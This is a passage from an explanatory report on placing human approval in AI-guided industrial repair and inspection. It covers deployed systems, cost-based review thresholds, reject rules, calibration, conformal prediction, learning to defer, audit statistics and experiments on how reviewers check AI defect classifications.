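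### Where deployed systems put the person

Manufacturers have put the person at very different points. Most of the information comes from the companies themselves, and they rarely publish error rates.

| System | Person's decision before any repair | Person's role afterwards | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Regensburg, car paint | None on the individual car | Finishes edges and inspects the body | Same arrangement in April 2024 |
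| GM and 3M at Spring Hill, car paint | No approval described | Some manual work may remain | Installed by February 2025, with more sites under consideration |
| GE Aerospace white-light robots, turbine disks | Accept, repair or reject | Not covered, since these robots only inspect | Person still decided in January 2026 |
| Avio Aero CT inspection, turbine blades | Confirms or rejects the AI's findings | Machining and further quality control follow | In production in January 2026 |
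| Rope Robotics, wind-turbine blades | Diagnoses the damage and starts the repair | Watches live images | A later project page calls the repair autonomous |

At Regensburg, people contributed their judgement before any car reached the system. Project manager Daniel Poggensee explains in Graser's press release that the team built its experience into the programming and that the algorithm now decides which features need work. The software therefore both classifies defects and decides what to do about them. People still help set up and optimise the 3M repair equipment, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Auto-body work is labor intensive, but 3M wants to automate it* (2023).

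BMW's descriptions of the final inspection vary. Graser writes that employees conduct it, while a video caption published the same day in BMW Group's *Automatic surface inspection and rework in the paint shop* (2023) says only that they check bodies "if necessary". BMW Group's *Automated Surface Processing* (2024) again describes employees carrying out the final inspection. If employees check only the areas that the laser marks, they are reviewing flagged items. The 2023 release describes a rollout to other plants as under way, but in 2024 the company was still assessing one.

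At Spring Hill, cars pass through a scanning ring at normal line speed while software finds and classifies defects, and robots then sand and polish them. Assembly's *General Motors and 3M Partner on New Robotic Paint System* reports that 3M's software sends information to the robot about every 10 milliseconds and can change the path after the tool touches the car. A person could not approve each of those changes, but could approve the list of repairs after the scan and before the robots start, along with limits on what the robots may do.

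A person may have time to approve each repair. FANUC America reports that some manual inspectors at GM saw up to 140 vehicles per shift, or one every three and a half minutes or so in an eight-hour shift. Approving three repairs at 20 seconds each would take one minute of that. However, the developers aimed to "eliminate nearly all manual intervention".

3M (2025) said GM was exploring more installations, and Assembly quotes Marcus Pelletier, a 3M research director, as saying other carmakers already use the technology. Pelletier also says 3M is looking at metal grinding for boats and trucks, and he sees uses on aircraft composites. A design with no approval point may suit clear coat, but 3M would need to reconsider it for parts that are harder to restore.

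At GE Aerospace, an inspector decides whether to accept, repair or reject a turbine disk after robots scan it. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026), a company article, describes two robots that scan these disks, the rotating parts that carry an engine's turbine blades. GE first deployed the robots in a repair shop in autumn 2024. The system records the disk's serial number and assigns a numerical value to each anomaly. The inspector can start the scan, do another job and return to make the decision, which does not interrupt the scan.

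GE is also automating repair. Hepher and Singh, reporting for Reuters in February 2026, describe a technician in Singapore teaching a robot to blend compressor blades, which had until then been done entirely by hand. The technician files each blade to within a few thousandths of an inch by eye and feel. GE Aerospace (2026) announced the same month that it would invest up to $300 million in Singapore between 2025 and 2029, under a plan that covers both AI-enabled inspection and automated repair. Neither account specifies who would approve a blend if GE connected the inspection system to the repair robot.

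Avio Aero, a GE Aerospace company in Italy, now has its inspectors verify an AI's findings instead of reviewing all the data manually. The company makes 3D-printed blades for the low-pressure turbine of the GE9X engine and examines representative ones with computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to show their interior. According to Avio Aero's *AI-assisted Computed Tomography (CT) inspection in production for GE9X turbine blades* (2026), the AI reviews the scans first, then certified operators confirm its findings and deal with false calls, which keeps good blades from being scrapped. Avio Aero says the new method is faster and more consistent and maintains the required quality standards. It mentions no second look at scans in which the AI found nothing. Without one, any defects the AI misses will get through this step, although later quality control may catch some of them.

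Makers of wind turbine repair robots have so far relied on a remote operator. Rope Robotics, a Danish company, hoists its robot to a blade to repair a front edge worn away by rain. The robot sends images to an operator, who diagnoses the damage and starts the repair, according to CompositesWorld's *Rope Robotics automates onshore wind turbine blade repairs*. The robot then sands the area, cleans it and applies a protective coating. The company claims this is about four times as fast as manual repair at half the cost, and says it is investing in AI to make repairs autonomous.

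It may have done so already. Energy Cluster Denmark's *Intelligent robot reduces wind turbine blade repair costs by up to 66%*, an undated page about a project with Rope Robotics, describes a robot "autonomously carrying out the repair work". This could mean that no operator starts the repair, or only that no technician has to hang from a rope to do it. At LEBO Robotics in Japan, an operator similarly controls the robot from the ground. The Government of Japan (2025) reports that the company expects to offer fully autonomous robots within a few years.

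### A rule for placing the approval

An approval can catch only errors that have already occurred, which is a reason to place it late. But it can prevent harm only before the harm happens and while the person can still see the evidence. The approval therefore belongs at the last point before an effect that nobody can undo or that nobody would see later.

Suppose 1,000 proposed repairs include 20 false calls, 10 bad toolpaths and 5 misplaced tools, and a reviewer spots every error that the available evidence reveals. Approving the labels would prevent 20 bad repairs. Approving the toolpaths, with the labels and images still in view, would prevent 30. Approving just before contact would prevent all 35 if the reviewer still had the earlier evidence, but with only a live picture of the tool above the part, the reviewer might catch just the 5 misplaced tools. An inspection after the repair would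 be too late to prevent any of the bad repairs.

Manufacturers and builders already use parts of this rule. *When to Inspect!* (Tang and Tang, 1996), a short note based on a 1994 review of screening methods, recommends inspecting before costly procedures, before steps that cover up faulty items and before assembly that makes rework expensive. According to Acumen's *Mandatory inspections*, guidance for Australian architects, mandatory inspections usually take place before later construction conceals the work. The National Academies' *Extensions and Alternatives to Inspection* lists signs that construction work needs planned inspection, including work that will be hard to reach for repair and repetitive work in which one fault would require many repairs. The second sign also fits a robot that applies the same wrong setting to many parts.

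Under the rule, a person approves the repair of a nicked compressor blade before the tool first touches it, because removed metal can't be put back. Each later pass also removes metal permanently, so a pause between passes makes sense when the blade is close to its limit. The in-engine robot of Alatorre and colleagues largely follows this pattern. Its operator gives the final approval while the robot is still in place, since correcting the blend later would mean sending the robot back in through the inspection port.

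A wind-turbine blade repair needs two approvals: one before sanding, because sanding removes material, and one before coating, because the coating hides the sanded surface. Rope Robotics' operator approves the start of the repair and could use the live images to check the surface before coating, but CompositesWorld does not mention a required stop at that stage.

The rule is harder to apply to car paint. Sanding permanently removes clear coat, so a strict reading would require a person to approve the sanding of every speck, even though a mistake there usually does little harm. The rule can identify where an approval should go, but whether that approval is worth having depends on how serious a mistake would be.

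Some robots only move parts. GFT Technologies, a software company, has demonstrated a system that can remove defective parts from a car assembly line. GFT's head of manufacturing, Brandon Speweik, told Robotics & Automation News that the system acts when the AI is confident and pulls other parts aside for a person to review. A removed part is still intact, so approval can wait until someone is about to scrap it. A defective part left on the line is more urgent because, according to Speweik, it can become part of a larger assembly within seconds.

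A person who approves the repair before the tool touches the part can prevent harm from false calls, but missed defects need a separate check. They do harm when the part is coated or enters service, so a manufacturer that wants to prevent both kinds of harm also needs someone to examine the whole part before coating or release.

### The pressure to approve

A serious drawback of late approval is that the person may feel pushed to agree. Once the robot is ready to grind, the part is in its fixture and other work is waiting, so refusing is more disruptive than it would have been an hour earlier.

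Jet-engine repair is under this kind of pressure. Hepher and Singh report that engines can wait months for maintenance and that GE wants to raise repair volume in Singapore by 33% without enlarging the site. For one type of turbine nozzle, GE aims to cut turnaround from 40 days in 2021 to 21 days by 2028. This pressure shows why a technician might hesitate to hold up a robot, but it is not evidence that anyone there approves bad repairs. Hepher and Singh note that the work must follow approved procedures and strict quality controls.

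A better answer to schedule pressure than moving the approval earlier is to settle the criteria before the part reaches the robot. People who review labels also have deadlines, and an earlier approval would miss any errors introduced after it. The National Academies describe construction plans in which designers, builders and inspectors agree in advance on when to accept or reject work, partly to reassure owners who worry that contractors will put schedule ahead of quality. A plan for blade repair could set the maximum depth of a blend, the images the reviewer must see and who has the authority to refuse. The person at the robot could then point to an agreed limit instead of arguing for a delay.

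Manufacturers can also make it less disruptive to refuse a repair. GFT's system pulls uncertain parts aside without stopping the line, and a repair cell could put a disputed blade on a rack and load the next one. This would not work for a blade still inside an engine, or for a robot attached to a wind turbine 100 metres above the ground, which has no other work while it waits.

The manufacturer can also split the approval between two people. One reviews labels and dispositions in batches, away from the robot, and the other briefly checks the part, plan and tool position just before contact. In the example of 1,000 repairs, the early review would stop the 20 false calls, leaving 15 bad repairs for the person at the robot to refuse. Each refusal would still delay production, so the manufacturer has to schedule time for it.

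## Which classifications need a person

Review takes people's time and doesn't catch every error, so a manufacturer has to decide which proposed repairs to send to a person. It can do this by comparing the harm a reviewer would probably prevent with the cost of the review.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed repair is right and C the cost of a wrong one. If the robot acts without review, the expected cost is (1 − p)C.

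A review costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and any delay. The reviewer lets through a share m of the wrong repairs, and each of these still costs C. By mistake, the reviewer also blocks a share f of the right repairs. Each of those costs D, because the part then waits for a second look or moves on with its defect. The expected cost with review is therefore

c + (1 − p)mC + pfD

Review is cheaper than letting the robot act when

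(1 − p)(1 − m)C > c + pfD

The left side is the harm the reviewer can expect to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the harm the reviewer can expect to cause. Solving for p gives the threshold below which review pays:

p < [(1 − m)C − c] / [(1 − m)C + fD]

The figures in this example are invented, and the currency is arbitrary. Suppose that c = 10, m = 0.3, f = 0.02 and D = 200, and that wrongly grinding a compressor blade costs 5,000 and wrongly sanding a speck of paint costs 20.

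| | Blade (C = 5,000) | Paint (C = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Review pays when p is below | about 0.996 | about 0.22 |
| Expected cost without review, at p = 0.95 | 250.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected cost with review, at p = 0.95 | 88.80 | 14.10 |

A person should approve a blade repair even when it is 99% likely to be right, but should not be asked to approve a paint repair that is only 50% likely to be right.

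The threshold also depends on when the review happens. If the robot and the part stood idle while the reviewer decided, c might rise from 10 to 100, and the blade threshold would fall to about 0.97. This is a reason to do as much of the review as possible away from the robot.

A reviewer who mostly agrees with the AI has a similar effect. If m rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the blade threshold also drops to about 0.97, and at p = 0.95 the review saves only 11.20 instead of 161.20. On paint, such a review costs 10 and prevents at most 2 of harm, so it is never worthwhile. A manufacturer that used m = 0.9 would conclude that fewer blades need review, but it would do better to improve the review. It should measure m with reviewers who can see the AI's answer, as they will in practice.

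The value of p must cover the whole repair, including the toolpath and the position of the tool. If the label is right 98% of the time, the toolpath 99% and the position 99.5%, and the errors are independent, p is only about 0.965. The classifier's confidence score is at best an estimate of the probability that the label is right.

### Leaving the part alone

The robot could also leave the part alone. Let L be the cost of doing so when the part needed the repair. If every wrong repair would be on sound material, the expected cost of leaving the part alone is pL.

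On a car, a blocked repair and a skipped one both leave the speck in the paint, so L equals D, which is 200 here. On a blade, a blocked repair leads to a second look, but a skipped one returns the blade to service with the notch still in it. If that costs 50,000, the cheapest choice depends on p as follows.

| Part | Leave alone | Send to a person | Let the robot act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade, L = 50,000 | p below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.996 | above 0.996 |
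| Paint, L = D = 200 | p below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.22 | above 0.22 |
| Paint, L = D = 30 | p below 0.40 | never | above 0.40 |

For paint, asking a person is worthwhile only in a narrow range, and never if a missed speck costs only 30. In the earlier 10,000-region example, 95 of the 293 proposed repairs were on real defects, so p averaged about 0.32. If nothing distinguished one proposal from another, the robot should sand them all when a missed speck costs 200 and leave them all when it costs 30, without asking a person in either case.

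The figures for blades call for more caution because a repair can also be wrong when the AI misnames a real nick or puts the tool in the wrong place. A blade left alone in those cases still has the nick. A manufacturer could reasonably send blades with a very low p to a person as well, instead of returning them to service automatically.

### Reject rules

The hard part is finding p for each case. Researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it in terms of the expected loss from the best available answer:

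r(x) = min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) ℓ(y, ŷ)

Here x is the image, y the true label, ŷ the classifier's answer and ℓ the loss from giving that answer when y is true. The classifier answers if r(x) is below a fixed penalty for declining and declines if it is above.

Under Chow's rule, a case goes to a person when p is below 1 − c/C, where C is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the cost of declining to answer. With the earlier figures, the threshold is 0.998 for the blade and 0.5 for paint. Chow's rule uses a fixed cost for declining, regardless of what happens next. The cost rule accounts for the reviewer's mistakes, so its thresholds are lower, at 0.996 for the blade and 0.22 for paint.

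Some manufacturers can't put a price on a wrong repair. Franc and colleagues show two other ways for them to reach the same kind of rule. The first sets the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the classifier answers, then has it answer as many as possible. The second sets the share of cases the classifier must answer, then minimizes the error rate among them. Both lead to a threshold on expected loss, with a random choice for cases exactly on it if needed. For example, if reviewers had time for only 100 of the 293 proposed repairs, they should take the 100 with the highest expected loss. This requires only a score that ranks the cases correctly, even if its values are wrong as probabilities.

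When costs set the threshold, the probability has to be accurate only near it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes, where a wrong answer costs 1 and rejection costs 0.2. The classifier should answer "positive" whenever the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. For the blade, though, the estimate must be much more precise, because it has to distinguish 0.99 from 0.997.

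Chow's rule gives the lowest expected cost only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal and proposes a separate one for each class. Separate thresholds suit a classifier that is overconfident about scratches but not about dents.

The simulated gear-inspection system of Cao and colleagues sets separate confidence thresholds for "no defect", "wear" and "breakage". Each threshold is the lowest confidence at which validation inspections reaching that conclusion stayed within the target error rate. The system must also scan the suspect tooth and its neighbours enough times before it reports a defect, and every tooth at least once before it reports no defect. This scanning requirement is useful because it does not rely on the model's confidence. However,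 the researchers had only 30 validation inspections of each kind of gear. Even if 30 independent inspections produced no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate would be 9.5%. An inspection that runs out of time ends with whatever conclusion the system has reached, so a repair cell should send those parts to a person.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Score calibration tries to make the classifier's confidence usable as a probability. A common method, Platt scaling, passes the raw score s through a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

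calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(s / (1 − s))))

Engineers choose a and b so that the results fit labelled images not used for training. In four of its five inspection tasks, *Beyond CLIP* fits them using 17 to 25 images per class. That may be enough to correct general overconfidence, but 50 images in total are too few to show whether a score of 0.996 is accurate.

A classifier can make every decision correctly and still give poor probabilities. Jev, a model in *Beyond CLIP* that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers, classified all 78 test images of metal pans correctly, but its probabilities after calibration were off by about 0.2 on average. A manufacturer using a threshold of 0.996 would send many correct decisions to a person.

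A well-calibrated classifier can still be no help in choosing which repairs a person should review. If 99% of proposed repairs are right and the classifier scores every one at 0.99, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its scores to find the wrong 1%. Calibration guarantees only that the scores match the classifier's average accuracy under conditions like those in the calibration images.

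*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) shows how a poorly chosen threshold can waste reviewers' time. The system classifies six kinds of defect in steel. It sends a case to a person if the top score is below 0.90 or is less than 0.10 ahead of the second. Otherwise, it recommends accepting, reworking or rejecting the steel according to the severity assigned to that type of defect.

| Top score | Test images | Correct | Decision |
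|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 12 | Person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 223 | Person |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 33 | Automatic |

The classifier was right on 268 of 270 images, but the rule sent 237 of the 270, about 88%, to a person. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with only 14 reviews. Adopting that threshold would be risky because it would rest on two errors that the researchers had already seen. All 33 automatic decisions were correct, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89.4% to 100%, so they cannot show that the system meets the blade threshold of 99.6%.

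A different threshold would not fix two other weaknesses in the design. It assigns severity by defect type, so a confident "scratch" classification always leads to a recommendation to accept, however deep the scratch is. The training images also include no defect-free steel, so the classifier must label any defect-free surface as a defect. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya found that accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.8% when they added mild blur, noise and brightness changes to the test images, and to 38.5% with stronger changes.

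Calibration often fails under this kind of distribution shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite photographs with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. They fitted temperature scaling, another standard correction, to clean images. Under moderately heavy cloud, the average calibration error of the models trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. A different type of classifier on top of the models roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

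Sending the least confident cases to a person did not help much either. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. That gain fell towards zero as the cloud thickened, because the models were confident in many of their wrong answers. At the heaviest cloud level, average accuracy was 0.15 and the models were still overconfident. A dirty lens or a failed lamp could cause the same problem in a factory, although satellite images are very different from factory images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for shift in the model's internal representation of the image, for example by measuring how far it lies from the nearest training examples. They have not shown that this would fix calibration.

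### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label with a score. A robot can act when the set contains exactly one label and defer to a person when it contains several. Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis*, set out the basic method:

1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits an image, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that label.
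2. Calculate this score for the true label of each of n calibration images, which the classifier has not seen in training.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.80, so the set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.20. If an impact mark has probabilities of 0.95 for "nick", 0.04 for "dent" and 0.01 for "scratch", the set contains only "nick". If the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the set contains "nick" and "dent", and a person decides. Human review is useful here because the Army manual allows different depths for nicks and dents. A set can also be empty, and that case should go to a person too.

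The method guarantees that the set contains the true label at least 1 − α of the time. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce large sets and many deferrals. A stricter guarantee needs more calibration images. For α = 0.004, the method needs at least 249, because with fewer it has to include every label in the set. A manufacturer that wanted this guarantee for each defect type separately would need at least 249 images of each.

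The guarantee limits the error rate across all parts, but the rate can be higher among the parts the robot acts on. Suppose α = 0.05 and the sets for 50 of 1,000 parts miss the true label. If the robot acts only on the 400 parts whose sets contain a single label, and all 50 misses are among them, it acts on the wrong label 12.5% of the time. A manufacturer therefore needs to measure the error rate among single-label parts directly.

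Dekhovich and colleagues use the method to decide when to stop scanning a semiconductor wafer. A wafer can have several types of defect at once, so each type gets its own set, which can contain "present", "absent", both or neither. The system scans one patch at a time and stops when every set has exactly one member. On average, it scanned about 61% of a wafer, and it identified every defect type correctly on 97.9% of wafers. That figure rose to 98.4% when a second classifier took over wafers that were still unresolved after a full scan. A repair cell could send such unresolved cases to a person.

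In this system, raising the allowed miss rate, α, from 0.05 to 0.10 made the robot scan more. The largest version scanned 70.1% of each wafer instead of 56.3%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 97.7% to 98.0%. A higher α lowers the cut-offs, which leaves more sets empty, and the robot keeps scanning when a set is empty. An engineer who lowered α to make the robot more careful would therefore have made it stop sooner. Manufacturers should test how a setting affects the whole system instead of relying on its name.

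Conformal prediction's guarantee requires the calibration images and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent samples from one unchanging process meet this condition, but images taken before and after a change of lighting do not. The software can keep producing single-label sets after the change, with no sign that the guarantee no longer holds. Adjusting the procedure can also invalidate the guarantee. Dekhovich and colleagues calculate a set of cut-offs, use it to decide when scans stop, and then refine the cut-offs using those scans. They note that the exact guarantee no longer applies once the refined cut-offs control the scanning.

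### Learning to defer

The methods so far estimate whether the AI is right, and learning to defer also estimates whether the person would be. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the system hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the classifier is 70% sure that a mark is a nick and inspectors are right about 90% of similar marks, the system defers. If inspectors are right about only 60%, it keeps the case, although neither 60% nor 70% is high enough to justify grinding a blade.

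To train such a system, engineers add a "defer" output to the classifier's list of defect types. Let q(y) be the share of the total score that the network gives to the true label, and q(defer) the share it gives to deferring. The training loss for each example is

−log q(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

The first term of the loss rewards the network for a high score on the true label. The second rewards a high score for deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right. In use, the system defers when the "defer" output scores at least as high as every defect type. The loss is consistent, meaning that the network that minimises it also minimises the combined errors of the classifier and the expert.

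The standard form of learning to defer counts every mistake equally and ignores the expert's time. Some versions add a penalty for deferring to the expert, but the consistency results in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) hold only for a specific penalty, so a manufacturer that changes it can't assume they still apply. According to the paper, distribution shift could also noticeably reduce performance.

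People's performance changes too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If blade reviewers changed in the same way, the share of false calls they let through would rise from about 17% to 28%, an increase of almost two-thirds. The blade threshold would stay close to 0.996, so a manufacturer would do more good by shortening review sessions than by recalculating the threshold.

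Mou and colleagues propose a method that considers whether the expert was right on recent cases, so it can defer less often when the expert is doing badly. It outperformed standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts, some of which reproduced the changing accuracy of real people labelling images. To use this method, a factory would need to find out fairly quickly whether its reviewers were right. That may be possible for paint, which an inspector sees again within the hour, but a wrong decision on a blade could take much longer to discover.

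### Cases that always go to a person

For some cases, a manufacturer should always have a person review the AI's classification, whatever its confidence score. One reason is that nobody could show the AI is accurate enough. If a wrong repair cost 1,000,000 and the other figures stayed the same, review would be worth its cost unless the chance of error was below about 1 in 50,000. Showing an error rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 150,000 independent cases without an error, and no repair shop is likely to have that many examples of a rare flaw.

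This justifies a fixed rule for safety-critical zones, such as the root of a blade, and for named defect types, such as cracks. A rule based on location is easier to apply reliably, since the software can compare the position of the indication with a map of the part. A rule based on type depends on the classifier that may have made the mistake. If the classifier labels a crack as a scratch, a rule that defers every "crack" has no effect. It is safer to defer whenever "crack" appears anywhere in the conformal set, or whenever its probability exceeds a low limit such as 1%.

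A conformal set cannot contain a label that the classifier has never learned, so it does not catch a type of flaw missing from the classifier's list. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that a classifier of bird photographs wrongly accepted 16.3% of the images of unknown species as known ones. The rate was 44.2% among the images of unknown species to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. Raising the confidence threshold is therefore a weak defence against a new flaw that looks like a familiar one.

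In gas-turbine repair, engineering experts already review defects that the repair manual doesn't cover. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, about 2022) describes the process for power-plant turbines. Inspectors first document all the damage to a part, and engineers then look up the permitted repair for each defect in the manual. Rare defects and complicated combinations may not be in the manual, so the experts examine those individually and record their decisions. Every year or two, they use these records to update the manual.

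The software Zhu and colleagues built follows the same division. It looks up the repair for defects in the manual. For other defects, a decision tree trained on the experts' past decisions suggests whether to use the part as it is, rework it or scrap it. The engineers the researchers interviewed wanted suggestions they could correct rather than automatic decisions, and the system can use their corrections to retrain the model.

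The software also guards against lenient suggestions by choosing the most serious option whose probability is above a threshold, for example 30%. If the model gives 40% for using the part, 22% for rework and 38% for scrap, the software suggests scrap. On real company data, this reduced the share of suggestions that were too lenient from 8.0% to 5.0%, while the F1 score fell by half a point to 88.5%.

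In a choice between two options, a 30% threshold is right only if being too lenient is about 2.3 times as bad as being too strict (0.7 divided by 0.3). Zhu and colleagues warn that a part passed too leniently could destroy a whole turbine, so the real ratio is probably much higher. But a lower threshold would scrap more parts that engineers could have repaired, and scrapping is permanent. With 5% of suggestions still too lenient, these cases are far from the blade threshold, so leaving the decision to an engineer is the right choice.

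### How review is relaxed and restored

A new system has no track record to justify skipping review, so manufacturers can start by running it while people keep making the decisions. Landing AI, a machine-learning company, did this with a manufacturer of refrigeration compressors. To find leaks, the manufacturer fills each compressor with air and lowers it into a tank of water, and an inspector watches for bubbles. Landing AI pointed a camera at the tank and used one model to detect bubbles. A second model inferred the inspector's decision from the indicator lights as the inspector used a robot arm to sort the compressors.

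When the AI's classification differed from the inspector's, an expert elsewhere watched the video and decided which was right. If the AI was wrong about a familiar kind of bubble, the example went into the training set. Unfamiliar kinds went into the test set for later versions. After two months of improvements, the team tested the system on 50,000 cases in which it was certain. Its classification differed from that of human experts in five cases and was right in four of them. The system was too uncertain to classify 3% of cases, which went to a person.

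One known error in 50,000 suggests a true error rate below about 1 in 10,000, even allowing for chance. But the expert saw only the cases where the AI and the inspector disagreed, so the count leaves out any error they both made, such as missing the same faint stream of bubbles. A manufacturer that copies this arrangement should also send the expert a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

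Once some cases skip review, random audits can show whether skipping it is still safe. The software picks some of the cases that would have gone straight to the robot and sends them to a person. For repairs, the person should review them before the robot acts. The choice must be random, because a sample of suspicious-looking cases would not represent the rest.

If auditors find no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

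| Audited cases | Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0 | 8.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 748 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |

Based on the earlier figures, the robot could blend blades without human review after about 750 error-free audited cases, which would take 15 weeks at 50 cases a week. Each type of repair needs its own count. If only 40 of 3,000 audited cases involved pitting, an error rate of up to 7% on pitting would still be plausible, even with no errors among those 40.

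The bound also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 70%, the true upper bound after 3,000 clean cases is 0.14% instead of 0.1%. The error can be much larger if the cases are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases came from just 30 engines, and the blades in each engine tended to share the same damage and lighting. In the worst case, the audit would provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, which would put the bound near 10%.

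A manufacturer should decide in advance which audit results will restore human review. If a single error is enough, even a system with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 53% chance of triggering review in an audit of 748 cases. The manufacturer could instead allow one error and audit more cases, about 1,200 for the same bound of 0.4%. But a single error that could have put a dangerous part into service should still restore review for that type of repair until someone has found the cause.

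Audits are slow to reveal a sudden change, so the manufacturer also needs to monitor the conditions the AI works in. Landing AI put QR codes at the corners of the water tank so that software could tell if the camera had moved, and trained a model to recognise when the water was too murky. A paint or blade cell could photograph a reference part at the start of each shift. If the image differs from the usual one, every case goes to a person until someone corrects the fault.

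A model update also restarts the audit count, because the earlier results describe the old model. The new version may fix some errors and introduce others, and its scores may mean something different, so engineers have to recalibrate it and set the thresholds again. Landing AI retrained its model every week, ran each new version in parallel with the old one, and switched only if the new one did better. For blades, weekly updates would never leave enough time to collect 750 audited cases, so the manufacturer would have to update less often or keep a large set of independent test cases for each new version.

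## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors, and how to design the review

Human review protects a part only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong, and people often don't. They miss more flaws when flaws are rare, and they tend to accept an answer already on the screen. Manufacturers can design the review to counter these tendencies, although the evidence for some remedies is limited.

### How well factory workers check an AI

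*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The workers, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average, approved or rejected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. Each worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking where the board differs from a faultless one.

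The published rates imply these average results per worker:

| | Defective boards passed, out of 28 | Sound boards rejected, out of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Worker with the score only | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Worker with the score and heat map | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Workers who had only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone. They missed 18% of the defects, close to the 20% assumed earlier for a person inspecting without AI. The main cause was that they sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. They did this for only 6.5% of its right answers, but because the AI was right on 195 of the 200 images, this added about 13 errors per worker. Blind trust contributed less, since they overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong answers.

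Workers with the heat map overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong answers and only 1.4% of its right ones, and they took no longer, at about five seconds an image. But almost all of their advantage over the AI alone came from sound boards. They found 93.0% of the defects and the AI found 92.9%, so their review saved good boards from scrap but barely reduced the number of bad ones that got through.

The AI made only five errors in this test, so the figures for overruling it are based on very few images. Defects were also more common than in the workers' normal work, as Senoner and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint.

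The heat map helped people recruited online by a similar amount, but it helped radiologists less. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with a heat map made fewer false calls than those without one, but both groups found 90.4% of the lesions. The group with the heat map also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong answers, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. On difficult images, a heat map may therefore make people slightly more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

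### Highlights in the wrong place

A heat map marks where the AI found something unusual, but not why it is unusual or what type of defect it is, according to a circuit-board example in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026). The map can't help a reviewer tell a nick from a dent, and it can mark the wrong spot.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) used two laboratory experiments to measure how much harm a misplaced highlight does. Each had 30 participants, mostly young adults from a university's participant pool. Participants first read whether a simulated AI had found a fault in a photograph of 81 chocolate bars in a mould. They then had five seconds to look at the photograph and decide whether it contained a faulty bar. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The AI's answers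 and boxes were right 70% of the time.

These are the error rates from the second experiment, which used only the hardest type of fault:

| What the AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it correctly | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault but marked a sound bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault, so marked nothing | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Marked a sound bar when there was no fault | 9.5% | 6.7% |

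Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Because most boxes were right, they cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. But when a box marked a sound bar and the fault was elsewhere, participants missed more than half of the faults. Eye tracking showed that with a misplaced box, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%. Many seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong inside it and ended their search early.

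Whether highlights help therefore depends on how often they mark the defect. In Deng's test, one detector's highest-scoring spot touched the defect in only three of 43 alarms. At the error rates from the chocolate experiment, reviewers using that detector would miss about 13 of the 43 defects without highlights and about 22 with them. A manufacturer should measure how accurately its detector locates defects before showing highlights to reviewers.

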